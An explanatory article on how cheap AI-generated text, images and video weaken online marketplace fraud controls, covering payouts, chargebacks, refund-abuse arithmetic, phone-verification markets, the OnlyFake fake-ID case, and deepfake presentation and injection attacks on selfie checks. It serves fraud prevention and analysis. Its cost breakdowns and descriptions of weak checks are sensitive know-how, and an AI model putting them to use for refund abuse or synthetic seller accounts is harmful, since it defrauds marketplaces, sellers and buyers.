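# How cheap AI generation weakens fraud controls on online marketplaces

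## How online marketplaces relied on the cost of human effort

An online marketplace is a platform that lets third-party sellers and buyers trade, and that handles some of the payment, the reputation system and the disputes. Examples include Amazon's store for outside merchants, and Upwork and Fiverr, where people sell freelance work such as illustration, writing or code. Buyers usually pay strangers for something they haven't seen, and sellers ship goods or do work for people they don't know. Marketplaces make these risks acceptable with fraud controls such as identity checks, reviews, delays on paying sellers and rules about evidence in disputes.

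Many of those controls assume that fakes would stay few or poor because a convincing item, such as a product description, a review, a finished logo or a photo of a cracked screen, took a person time to make. This effort assumption is rarely written down. Generative AI weakens it because models now produce text, images, audio, video and documents on request at near-zero cost per item.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the same premise in institutions such as elections, courts, finance and journalism. Many of their procedures suit a world in which "certain proofs were costly to fabricate and therefore informative". Applying this to marketplaces is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since marketplaces base many decisions on text and pictures that strangers upload.

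### One sale, step by step

Suppose someone wants to sell a table lamp for $60. The seller opens an account, and the marketplace or its payment company verifies the seller's identity by phone, document, selfie or business record. Banks call this KYC, "know your customer". *Risk and liability management with Connect*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, lists identity verification, anti-money-laundering checks, sanctions screening and a search of a card-industry list of high-risk businesses. No money has moved yet, but the marketplace has already taken on what Stripe calls account risk, the chance that this seller will later be unable or unwilling to cover chargebacks. A chargeback is a card payment that the cardholder's bank reverses, usually at the seller's or the marketplace's expense.

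The seller then posts a listing with a description, a few photos and a price. A buyer finds it, compares it with other lamps and reads earlier customers' reviews. If the listing or the reviews are false, an honest rival loses a sale at this stage and the buyer is about to risk $60, but neither can know it.

The buyer enters a card number and the card's bank authorises the payment. Authorisation confirms that the card works and can cover $60, but it does much less to establish who is typing, so marketplaces add their own screening. Stripe's *Gestiona los reembolsos y las disputas*, a guide to refunds and disputes, recommends collecting ZIP codes and card security codes at checkout and setting velocity limits, which cap how many actions an account, card or device may take in a given time. If the card turns out to be stolen, the true cardholder complains and the bank reverses the payment. The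 business that took the order has to return the money and, as McKenzie explains in *The fraud supply chain*, pay a fee for the handling of the dispute. The fee is partly meant to make businesses work to prevent fraud.

Meanwhile the marketplace holds the money. By default, Amazon keeps a seller's funds until seven days after delivery to cover any refunds, claims and chargebacks, according to *Understanding Account Level Reserves*, a staff post by Micah_Amazon. If the lamp sells on 1 January and arrives on the 6th, the seller waits until about the 13th. For new sellers, Stripe suggests a fixed delay, such as two weeks, and an extra identity check for anyone who wants the money sooner.

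Custom work runs on a different clock. Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* sets out the sequence:

1. The client funds the order before the work starts.
2. The freelancer submits the deliverable, meaning the finished work that a seller hands over for payment.
3. The client has 14 days to approve it, request changes or ask for a refund. A request for changes resets the clock once the freelancer resubmits, and a freelancer who wants to contest a refund has seven days to do so.
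4. If the client does nothing, the money releases automatically.
5. A five-day security hold follows, as a guard against fraud and chargebacks, and then the freelancer can withdraw.

A seller can be paid a total of 19 days after submission even if nobody has looked at the work. Until then, the seller bears most of the risk because they have already shipped the lamp or drawn the logo. Much of that risk moves to the marketplace after the payout.

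The buyer may still object weeks later, either by requesting a refund through the marketplace or by filing a chargeback. Stripe attributes most chargebacks to products that fell short of what buyers expected. In the payment arrangement that marketplaces typically use, the processor immediately takes the disputed $60 and a flat dispute fee from the marketplace's balance. The marketplace can then recover the $60 from the seller's balance. If the seller has already withdrawn the money, that balance goes negative and the processor tries to collect from the seller's bank account. If the balance is still negative after 180 days, Stripe covers the gap from a reserve it holds on the marketplace's account. Stripe's guide describes the platform as "ultimately liable".

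In both fraud cases in Stripe's guide to risk, the platform ends up paying. In one, a shop took orders it never meant to fill and moved the money to an outside bank account before the customers noticed. In the other, a thief opened a seller account and bought from it with a stolen card. Platforms can also have to pay when an honest business fails. During the COVID pandemic, some hotels went out of business after guests had prepaid, and the platforms that had processed the bookings covered the chargebacks.

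Freelancers are more directly exposed to chargeback losses. According to Fiverr's *Chargebacks and freelancer protection*, the marketplace automatically cancels an order when the client files a chargeback, and the case then takes 45 days to three months. A freelancer who has already withdrawn the money owes it back as a debt on the account. If the client says they did not authorise the charge, Fiverr may compensate the freelancer for the main service, but only for a completed order and after a case-by-case review. The debt presumably puts pressure only on freelancers who want to keep their accounts. If a freelancer disappears, the marketplace bears the loss.

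### The controls and their effort assumptions

Marketplaces seldom explain their controls in terms of effort, so the premises in the last column are inferences from how each control works.

| Step | Control | Effort assumption (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Account opened | Code sent to a phone | Every account needs a number that someone must obtain and keep, so one person runs only a few accounts |
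| Account opened | Photo of an identity document, often with a selfie | A convincing forgery takes skill, and each new account needs another one |
| Listing posted | Detailed description and original photos | The writer has the item, or has spent real time pretending to; lazy fakes copy, and copies are easy to find |
| Reviews read | The reviewer's own words | Specific, varied praise takes minutes apiece, so fakes in bulk repeat themselves |
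| Card authorised | Velocity limits and a look at whether the order makes sense | Someone trying many stolen cards will not trouble to make each order look like a shopper's |
| Seller assessed | Believable order history | Months of varied orders and messages are too much work to invent |
| Work delivered | Finished deliverable | Custom work takes hours, so its existence shows that the seller did the job |
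| Money held | The buyer's review period | Filler is bad enough for a buyer to spot within days |
| Refund or chargeback | Photo of the damage | The buyer has a broken item at hand; staging or editing a picture is more trouble than a small refund is worth |

Some of these controls depend on human effort much more than others. A phone code tests whether someone controls a number. A payout hold works partly by delaying payment, and better writing doesn't shorten the delay. A review has no such safeguard unless the marketplace ties it to a confirmed purchase. Without that link, any value it has as evidence comes from the assumption that a customer took the time to write it.

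Freelance marketplaces give unusual weight to the deliverable. Upwork's protection for fixed-price work depends on whether the freelancer submits deliverables through the platform and whether they match the agreed scope. Fiverr's compensation rule depends on whether the order was completed. Both rules made sense when a file that matched the brief was by itself decent evidence that someone had spent hours working on it.

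Marketplace controls also depend on human reviewers having enough time for each case. Ferrara lists the idea that "a human can review the important items" among the supports of verification that are weakening. A support agent has time to study the photo in a refund claim because claims arrive only about as fast as people bother to make them. If they arrived ten times as fast, the agent would have a tenth of the time for each, even if the fakes were no better than before.

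### Fraud before generative AI

These controls never kept determined people out. Long before image models, forgers altered photos and documents in ordinary editing software. Sellers paid strangers to write reviews. Account farms opened profiles in bulk and sold them, and scripts filled in forms and tried card numbers faster than any person could. Ferrara acknowledges that fraud is much older than modern AI and says that what has changed is its economics and how easily people can carry it out.

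In an essay that doesn't mention AI, McKenzie, who has worked in and around the payments industry for years, describes card fraud as a business with specialised roles, like finance. Some people steal card numbers, sometimes tens of millions at once, as in the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target. Others, called cashers, buy the numbers and turn them into goods or money. Still others sell lists of email addresses, or software that gets spam past filters. They trade on forums and marketplaces that have customer service teams and reputation systems to stop fraudsters from defrauding each other. Criminals seem to have faced the same problem of trusting strangers as legitimate marketplaces, and to have adopted much the same controls.

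O'Reilly's *Marketplace Attacks*, a chapter of a handbook on fraud prevention, describes collusion on legitimate marketplaces, in which a buyer's account and a seller's account are used together and may well belong to one person. The aim can be to make money, gain an undeserved reputation through fake reviews, or launder money. The chapter also describes a "fraudster gig economy" that supports many of these schemes. Fraudsters could therefore pay others for the human effort that a control required.

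Fraudsters could get past identity checks, but not for free. A money mule, for example, receives stolen funds in a real bank account and passes them on, sometimes believing that this is a legitimate clerical job. McKenzie points out that mules pass identity checks easily because they really are who they say they are. But the checks still force the fraudster to recruit an actual person, who in McKenzie's example keeps 10% of the money and is very likely to attract the attention of a fraud department. This makes each fraudulent payout more expensive and slows the operation down.

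The card system also treats fraud as a matter of quantity. Stripe notes that Visa and Mastercard monitor dispute rates, and that a platform that exceeds their thresholds may face fines until its rate comes down. Disputes below the threshold are an ordinary business cost. McKenzie defends a version of this view with the line "The right amount of fraud is not zero," since measures strict enough to exclude every mule would also make it harder for ordinary people to open a bank account. The effort assumption therefore required only that fakes be scarce or clumsy enough for the reserves and support staff to handle those that got through, not that a convincing fake be impossible.

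### What models can make, and what it costs

Current image models can generate a picture from a written request or change a detail in an existing photo while keeping most of the original. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes a setting that helps with dense text and complex layouts, such as those in forms and invoices. The setting has no separate fee, so a picture of a document costs about as much as a picture of a lamp if both use the same number of tokens.

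Model makers charge by the token, a small chunk of text or image data. An English token averages around three quarters of a word, so a 500-word page is roughly 700 tokens. The text figures here are that count multiplied by the output prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list as of late November 2026. They exclude the cost of the written request, which adds little. The Google figures come from Google's August 2026 price list, which predates its Gemini 4 models.

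| Item | Model | Approximate cost | Prices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page of text | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.8 cents | OpenAI |
| One page of text | GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.7 cents | OpenAI |
| One page of text | GPT-6 Luna, at a discounted rate | 0.02 cents | OpenAI |
| Ten-page document, text only | GPT-6.2 Sol | 7 cents | OpenAI |
| One image | GPT-Image-2.6 | 2.5 cents | OpenAI |
| One image, 1024 pixels square | Nano Banana 2 Lite | 3.4 cents | Google |
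| One image, 1024 pixels square | Nano Banana 2 | 6.7 cents | Google |
| Ten seconds of video | Gemini Omni Flash | $1.00 | Google |
| One minute of live speech | GPT-Live 1.1 | 5 cents | OpenAI |

These figures are rough. The GPT-Image-2.6 price is based on an example that uses 823 tokens, and other quality settings can use more. Models that reason before they answer can also cost more per page, because Google, for example, bills the reasoning as output. But both companies halve the image price for requests submitted in batches. Speed is hardly a constraint either. The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images* puts the time for one picture at four seconds.

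Providers refuse some requests. OpenAI's image guide describes a safety check that can block either the request or the finished picture, so the model may refuse to make a particular fake even for someone who pays the list price. That price also doesn't cover what a fraudster still has to find elsewhere, such as a phone number that receives codes and a bank account that will accept the payout.

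## What changes when a convincing fake costs almost nothing to make

The price of a fake is only one of the things that decide whether a fraud pays. The attempt may fail or bring a penalty, and it uses up part of an account's life. A rough formula puts these together:

Expected profit per attempt = p·V − c − A/k − expected penalty

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the gain if it does, and c is the cost of making the fake. A is the cost of an account, and k is the number of attempts the account survives before the marketplace closes it. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, gives the same basic condition in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (posted in 2016). People who attack for money need their average gain to exceed their cost. His average includes failed attempts, and his cost covers everything from finding a victim to turning the result into money.

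### The arithmetic of a $20 refund

In a hypothetical case of refund abuse (getting a refund through a false claim), each claim is worth $20 and one in five succeeds, so a claim brings in $4 on average. If staging and editing a photo of the damage takes $5 of labour, the fraudster loses $1 per attempt. If a model makes the photo for 5 cents, the fraudster gains $3.95 per attempt before account costs and penalties.

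Better photo screening may still leave the fraud profitable. Halving the success rate to 10% leaves an expected profit of $1.95 per claim with a generated photo. Ignoring the cost of accounts and penalties, the fraudster breaks even when the success rate equals the cost of the photo divided by the payout, which is 25% for the $5 photo and 0.25% for the generated one. To stop the scheme by judging photos alone, the marketplace once had to reject just over three in four false claims, and would now have to reject more than 399 in 400.

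Accounts give it more to work with. The fraudster's $3.95 disappears if accounts are expensive enough or don't last long enough:

| Attempts an account survives | Account cost that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3.95 |
| 5 | $19.75 |
| 20 | $79.00 |

Suppose an account costs $10 and survives five attempts. A thousand claims then require $50 of pictures and $2,000 of accounts, and the fraudster makes a profit of $1,950. Free pictures would add only $50 to that profit. To make the fraud unprofitable, the marketplace has to raise the cost of an account above $19.75 or close accounts sooner.

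Payout rules also affect the fraudster's expected profit. If a marketplace holds a seller's payout until the first customers complain, a fraudulent seller has almost no chance of getting paid. When one attempt in five succeeds, paying a money mule 10% of a $20 payout costs the fraudster an average of 40 cents per attempt, eight times the price of the picture.

In theory, penalties could do the same job. A $5 deposit that buyers forfeit whenever a claim fails would cost this fraudster an average of $4 per attempt, just enough to stop the scheme. But it would also punish honest buyers whose claims are wrongly rejected, so a marketplace seems very unlikely to adopt it. Holding a seller's balance as a deposit is more realistic. Criminal penalties probably add little for frauds this small. McKenzie thinks the police are unlikely to pursue even people who regularly receive goods bought with stolen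 cards, although fraud departments will probably try to shut them down.

The formula simplifies by treating p and k as separate. Marketplaces often close accounts because of rejected claims, so a more convincing fake probably raises both p and k.

### Low-value targets

Cheap fakes matter most for small frauds. When the refund is $20, replacing $5 of labour with a generated photo turns the fraudster's loss into a profit. If the refund were $200, the same fraudster would already make $35 per attempt with $5 of labour, and a generated photo would raise that only to $39.95.

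Herley's 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* helps explain why attackers used to leave so many small targets alone. It separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from attacks that take effort for each victim. Spam is the standard scalable attack. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. An attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people and has to pick unusually valuable ones, so most people never face this kind of attack, even if they are careless about security.

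Staging a photo for a fraudulent refund claim used to take new effort every time. AI can now generate these photos in bulk, but fraudsters still have to pay for accounts, and that cost grows with the number of claims they attempt. Herley points out that any cost that rises in proportion to the number of attacks is enough to stop an attack from scaling, and mentions an old proposal to deter spam by charging a small fee per email. An account that costs $10 and lasts five claims works like a $2 fee on each claim.

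In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) calculates when it pays to attack everyone. The share of targets that would yield money has to exceed C/(G + C), where C is the cost of one attack and G is the net gain from a successful one. If 1% of targets would yield money, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. If attacks cost nothing, one such target is enough. For the $20 claim, the thresholds are 25% and 0.25%, the same break-even rates as before.

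Much of that 2012 paper is about how hard it is for attackers to tell good targets from bad ones. The title refers to one solution, an absurd story that drives away everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less time on people who will never pay. A fraudster whose claims cost 5 cents each has less need to know which shops give refunds easily, because they can try all of them for as long as their accounts last.

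Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in a related paper on hacking, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, that language models let attackers tailor their work to each victim and still reach many. Previously, attackers could either put a lot of work into one valuable target or run the same crude attack on millions. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so the small program wasn't worth the trouble. Mistakes hardly matter, since an attacker whose model gets one attempt in ten wrong loses only about a tenth of the proceeds.

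The same reasoning seems to apply to marketplaces, although none of this evidence is about them. A small shop selling one kind of lamp was once a poor target for a tailored false claim. Now a language model can describe a plausible fault in that lamp for less than a cent. According to the 2025 paper, some of its attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but those included searching whole collections of private email, a much bigger job than generating one photo and a paragraph of complaint.

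### Variety at the price of copying

Fraudsters could already make fakes cheap by reusing them. A $5 photo used in 100 claims costs 5 cents a claim, the same as a generated photo. But a marketplace can compare each new picture or text with earlier ones, and a match exposes every account that used it. Original fakes avoided such matches but cost too much for small frauds. AI generation lets fraudsters make a new fake each time for what it costs to reuse an old one.

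Cheap generation also lowers the cost of experimenting. Ferrara describes adversaries who produce thousands of variants of a message, image or persona and test which work best. In the refund example, 100 different photos cost $5. Learning which kind of photo gets a refund would raise p, though each test uses up some of an account's useful life.

Two hundred accounts with different writing styles may still share a device, a delivery address or a bank account, so controls that detect repetition can keep working if they check those details. A large scheme can also show up in totals. Herley notes that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide. A sudden rise in refunds for broken lamps, for example, would be visible even if every claim looked fine.

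### Faking is cheaper than checking

If a support agent costs $20 an hour and spends three minutes on a refund claim, the check costs $1, which is 20 times the cost of a 5-cent fake. The marketplace also has to pay to check honest claims, because it doesn't know in advance which claims are false.

Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 refund claims of $20 each, and 5% are false. Checking them all costs $10,000. Even if the agents catch every fake, they save 500 refunds, which is also $10,000. If fewer than 5% are false, the marketplace loses less money by paying every claim without checking. A sensible business may therefore do this for small claims, and anyone who notices can submit false ones with a very high chance of being paid.

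That policy lasts only while few people abuse it. If false claims rise to 20% of the same 10,000, paying them costs $40,000 and checking becomes worthwhile again. By then the marketplace needs many more agents, and honest buyers wait longer for their money. Ferrara describes this as the burden of verification shifting onto institutions. Ferrara doesn't measure the effect, and the figures here are invented, but the imbalance follows whenever a person has to examine something a machine made in seconds.

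### Spence's condition for a costly signal

Economists use the idea of a costly signal to explain more generally why effort used to be informative. A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it is harder or more expensive for dishonest or less able people to perform. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed the idea for hiring, where employers can't see how productive an applicant will be. Spence counts time and unpleasantness as costs along with money. If studying were equally costly for everyone, strong and weak applicants would all make the same choice, and employers couldn't use a diploma to tell them apart.

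In the paper's example, members of one group are worth 1 to the employer and members of a second group are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs someone in the first group y and someone in the second y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

- The less productive group stays away if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* has to be more than 1.
- The more productive group studies if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* has to be less than 2.

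Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts people correctly, even though education in this example doesn't make anybody more productive. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gives the general version. If the two groups' productivities are f₁ and f₂ and a unit of education costs them c₁ and c₂, the requirement e* has to satisfy

(f₂ − f₁)/c₁ < e* < (f₂ − f₁)/c₂

When the costs c₁ and c₂ are equal, the two ends of the range meet and no requirement works. If both costs are zero, everyone meets any requirement.

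Spence wrote about ability, but the same logic applies to honesty. An honest buyer with a broken lamp can photograph it in a minute. A liar had to spend $5 to fake the photo, more than the $4 that a claim brought in on average, so asking for a photo deterred liars and barely troubled honest buyers. When a fake costs 5 cents, lying is profitable and the request no longer separates the two. The problem is worse for deliverables, because an honest illustrator still spends hours on a drawing while a cheat spends minutes. Written bids for work seem to have lost much of their value as a signal in the same way. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that tailored proposals on Freelancer.com stopped predicting successful jobs after language models spread.

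Some signals still work after they become cheaper, though. If education in Spence's example became a hundred times cheaper for both groups, a requirement between 100 and 200 would separate them as well as before. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) finds something similar in a model where AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones. Sometimes both groups send the same application. In other cases the stronger applicants still stand out, but they have to produce much more, and the extra work can outweigh the effort AI saved them.

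This escape works only if the signal has room to improve. In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Does AI Cheapen Talk? (Bo Cowgill Pt. 1)*, the economist Bo Cowgill suggests that AI often blurs differences because tests have a ceiling that too many people can nearly reach. Photos of damaged goods have such a ceiling, since no photo of a broken lamp is a hundred times better than an ordinary one. Vaccari's model also assumes that the stronger applicant keeps some cost advantage with AI, and it is hard to see what advantage an honest buyer has over a liar with an image model.

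The best experimental evidence concerns how well evaluators judge skill. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then compared evaluators' judgements with the writers' known expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4–9%, and evaluators wanted more of the costlier evidence, such as background investigations. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more from the tool than non-experts did, and screening became more accurate. The average increase in errors is modest, and nobody in these experiments was filing a false claim, so the 4–9% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for fraud.

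One possible replacement is a hard signal, Vaccari's term for evidence that AI can't easily substitute for, such as a supervised work trial. In the model, strong applicants turn to it first because it gives them the largest advantage over weak ones. But when a single company sells the AI tool, requiring more verification can lead the company to serve weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and employers can end up knowing less. This is probably a minor worry for marketplaces, whose users can choose among several AI providers.

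Reputation can also restrain sellers. Spence deliberately set aside markets where people return often enough to build a reputation, and treated the cost of signalling as a substitute for it. Marketplaces have many returning sellers with reputations to protect. But reputation restrains sellers only if new accounts are expensive, since otherwise a cheat can abandon an account with a bad reputation and open another.

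### Inputs that stay scarce

All of this assumes that a model can't produce accounts as easily as pictures, which is only partly true. A includes the cost of passing identity checks, and some of those checks rely on photos of documents and faces, which models can also make. An account stays expensive only to the extent that opening it requires something a model can't generate.

| Input | What a model can't supply | How fraudsters obtain it |
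|---|---|---|
| Working card | A number that a bank will accept | They steal cards in bulk or buy stolen ones |
| Payout account | A bank account in the name of a person or company | They recruit mules or buy companies |
| Aged account | Years in the marketplace's own records | They buy or take over other people's accounts |
| Physical goods | An object in a parcel and an address to receive it | They buy goods, often with stolen cards |

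Cards are probably the least scarce of these, since thieves steal them by the million. Cashing out is harder. Herley argues that the difficulty of recruiting mules limits the business of stealing bank passwords, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and a mule is useful only once or twice. That would explain anecdotal reports that stolen bank logins sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Cheap messages didn't make spammers very rich either. A network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

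Companies with bank accounts cost more. When McKenzie was closing a startup in Japan, an advertisement offered about $1,000 for such companies, and McKenzie concluded that the buyer was almost certainly a criminal. A fraudster who makes $3.95 per attempt would need 254 attempts to recover $1,000, and all of them would be traceable to the same company. Physical delivery also leaves a trail, because somebody has to receive the parcel at a real address.

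These limits protect some parts of a marketplace much better than others. A fake shop needs somewhere to receive its payouts, but a buyer who falsely claims that a lamp arrived broken can pay with their own card, get the refund on it and, if no return is required, keep the lamp. Refund abuse needs hardly any of the scarce inputs except an account in good standing, so cheap fakes probably change its costs and returns more than those of other frauds.

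Cheap AI also helps the marketplace. Cowgill and colleagues cite earlier research in which machine learning made evaluating candidates cheaper and more accurate. If a model could check a refund claim for 5 cents instead of the $1 a human agent costs, checking every $20 claim would pay for itself once 0.25% of claims were false, rather than 5%. The model could also compare the claim with delivery records and the account's earlier refunds, which an agent with three minutes may not have time to do. Herley also suggests decoys, such as phantom bank accounts, to waste an attacker's effort. Generated decoys would presumably be cheap, but they waste less of a fraudster's effort when the fraudster's own software does the work.

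The 0.25% figure is based on a check that catches every fake and never turns away an honest buyer. Real detectors make both mistakes, and wrongly denying a refund can cost far more than the 5 cents saved by not checking.

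## Fake identities and synthetic sellers

A marketplace account can cost a fraudster anything from a few cents to the price of a real company, depending on the identity checks. Buyers often have to do no more than enter a code sent to a phone, while sellers usually face stricter checks. According to Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026), prospective sellers must supply government-issued ID, business credentials, bank statements and proof of address, which Amazon compares with internal and outside databases where it can.

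The common checks run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it shows | What a model can imitate | What a model can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | Someone can receive messages at this number | Nothing useful | A working number |
| Photo of an identity document | Someone has a picture of a document with these details | The picture, including the desk under the document | A matching entry in a government database |
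| Selfie or live video | A face resembles the one on the document and seems to belong to a person at the camera | The face and its movements | A real person in front of an unaltered camera |
| Business record | A company with this name and number exists | Certificates, invoices, a website | The entry in the official register |
| Bank account | A bank accepted this customer, and money can reach them | A bank statement | An account that receives the payout |

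The checks in the last column protect a marketplace only if it consults the database or register. If staff only look at an uploaded company certificate, the check is no stronger than looking at a photo of a document.

### The market for phone codes

Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*. The index tracks the daily price of getting past phone verification, the weakest of these checks, on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Suppliers of these verifications run SIM farms, large banks of SIM cards that receive codes in bulk. A customer who wants a new account pays to receive one code on one number.

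The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* explains the method. The team identified 17 vendors, kept the ten with the most web traffic, and calculates prices from four of them at a time, with the others in reserve. It also records how many verifications each vendor has in stock. These are average prices from July 2024 to July 2025:

| Platform, all countries | Price | Country, all platforms | Price |
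|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | $0.08 | Russia | $0.08 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | United States | $0.26 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Australia | $3.24 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Codes for Amazon are cheap partly because one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card from codes in high demand, such as those for Facebook and Telegram, so whatever they earn from the other platforms is profit.

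List prices somewhat understate the real cost because many codes fail. When the team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms block and which often carry data identifying them as business lines. If the same rates applied to Amazon and customers paid for failures, a working verification would cost about 57 cents from the worse provider and 13 cents from the better one. Both are much less than the $10 account in the earlier refund example, but they cover only phone verification, and an Amazon seller account requires much more.

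This market depends on SIM cards rather than AI. Vendors bought hardware and rented it out, so platforms can no longer assume that one person can keep only a few phone numbers. Generative AI matters more once the accounts exist, since it can give each one a distinct writing style. Regulating SIM cards therefore seems a more direct remedy than detecting generated text. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, and the researchers hope to use the index to measure the law's effect.

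### Document photos and the OnlyFake case

The website OnlyFake sold images of identity documents that didn't exist, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, a February 2026 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. From about 2021 to 2024, customers used the site to generate roughly 10,000 or more images. They could choose driver's licences for any US state, US passports, Social Security cards, and passports from about 56 other countries, and could have the image look like a scan or like a photo of a document lying on a table. They paid in cryptocurrency and could buy as many as 1,000 fakes in a single package.

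OnlyFake's Ukrainian operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. The maximum sentence was 15 years. According to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*, the judge sentenced him in June 2026 to the year he had already spent in jail.

The press release about the 10,000 images never mentions AI, although people often describe them as AI-made and Law360 calls the site AI-driven. According to *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), an interview with Nazarenko after his release, he began by editing documents by hand, and one high-quality fake could take up to a week. Templates made this faster. He then built a website that filled in each customer's details automatically, and added generative AI only when it became mainstream soon afterwards. Much of the labour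 saving therefore probably came from ordinary software. Neither account shows how many of the images a generative model helped to make.

The number of images is also uncertain. Prosecutors gave 10,000 only as a minimum. Cox reports a price of $15 each, so 10,000 images would have brought in $150,000, an eighth of the forfeited sum. The site may have produced far more images, or its cryptocurrency may have risen in value.

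A $15 fake document is cheap enough for even small frauds to be profitable. In the refund example, an account that lasts for five claims is worth opening if it costs less than $19.75. A document and an Amazon phone code cost $15.12, which leaves a profit of $4.63 if the document always passes. If the marketplace rejects a quarter of the documents, the fraudster loses money. A fraudulent seller who expects to collect $2,000 in orders before the first complaint can afford many rejected documents.

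The documented uses of OnlyFake are mostly outside marketplaces. Prosecutors described customers getting past identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Cox adds that North Korean fake IT workers used the site. Such workers take remote jobs under false identities, so their use of OnlyFake is more relevant to freelance marketplaces, but it doesn't show how often those marketplaces accepted the documents.

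One defence, which Amazon uses, is software that looks for signs of forgery. Another is to check the details on a document against the issuer's records. A made-up licence number should fail this check, however good the picture is, but a generated image with a real person's details will pass.

### Selfies and deepfakes

Selfie checks are meant to catch applicants who have stolen a victim's details but don't have the victim's face. The software compares the applicant's face with the photo on the identity document. It usually also runs a liveness test, which looks for signs that a living person is present, for example by asking the applicant to turn their head.

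An impostor can use a deepfake, an AI-generated or altered image or video of a person, to attack this check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the impostor holds something up to the camera, such as a screen showing the victim's face. In an injection attack, the impostor sends the identity-checking software generated video in place of the camera's signal. Reflections and the edges of a screen can reveal a presentation attack. An injected video has neither, so defending against it requires confirming that the signal came from a real camera on an unaltered device.

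Inventing a person can be easier than impersonating a real one, because the same generated face can appear on the identity document and in the verification video. A match between the two is weak evidence of identity unless the marketplace can also compare the face with a photo from the authority that issued the document.

Public evidence about deepfakes in identity checks comes mainly from banking. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, FinCEN, warned that banks had reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often altered or generated identity documents. It listed a customer's use of a third-party webcam plug-in during a live check as one warning sign. Marketplaces use similar checks and presumably face similar attempts, but the banking reports don't measure how many fake sellers get through.

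Amazon has also used one-on-one video chats to vet prospective sellers, according to its 2022 brand protection report. An interviewer can ask unexpected questions about the business, which are harder to prepare for than a request to turn their head left. Live face-swapping software weakens the visual part of this check, but the person using it still has to know the answers. Interviews also take staff time, so they are much more practical for sellers than for buyers, who are far more numerous.

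### Building a seller or renting one

A synthetic seller is a seller account whose identity, history or business is partly or wholly fabricated. AI models can cheaply generate many of its parts, including a face, a document, invoices, a website and an invented shop owner with a life story. They can also keep the details consistent, so the address on the invoice matches the one on the bank statement.

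AI generation helps fraudsters less when a detail has to match a record that somebody else keeps. A model can generate a company certificate but can't add the company to an official register. Fraudsters therefore mix in real details, such as someone else's identity number, a purchased company or a money mule's bank account. The marketplace can check whether these details fit together. The name on the bank account may differ from the seller's, or a company that claims to sell lamps may have spent ten years repairing cars.

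A real person who lends their whole identity leaves far fewer inconsistencies for checks to find. Amazon describes schemes that pay people to set up seller accounts, which the organisers later sell to others. In 2025 Chinese police, working with Amazon, detained 151 brokers who had recruited or deceived people into opening accounts this way. Such a person can pass every check in the table, and better forgery detection makes no difference, because the document is genuine, the face is their own and their bank knows them.

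Stolen identities fall between the two. The name and number match official records, but the impostor's face doesn't match the document. Deepfakes probably help a fraudster most here, because they supply the one thing the stolen data lacks, a matching face.

Fraudsters who rent identities need another willing or deceived person for every new account, and that person wants money and may later talk to the police. The buyer of the account will probably use a different device and perhaps sell different goods. Amazon monitors accounts after registration and may verify a seller again if their activity looks unusual. A buyer who can no longer reach the original person may then lose the account, so a repeated check is useful even when the first one could not have detected anything.

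### Why counts of refused sellers are hard to read

Some marketplaces publish how many seller accounts they refuse, but Amazon's and TikTok Shop's figures aren't comparable. Amazon counts attempts by what it calls bad actors, while TikTok Shop counts all applications that didn't meet its requirements.

| Marketplace and period | Refused at registration | Also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2020 | 6 million | |
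| Amazon, 2021 | 2.5 million | |
| Amazon, 2022 | Over 800,000 | |
| Amazon, 2023 | Over 700,000 | |
| TikTok Shop, July–December 2023 | 2 million | Over 6 million sellers admitted |
| TikTok Shop, July–December 2024 | 1.6 million | Over 450,000 sellers deactivated |
| TikTok Shop, January–June 2025 | 1.4 million | Over 700,000 sellers removed |

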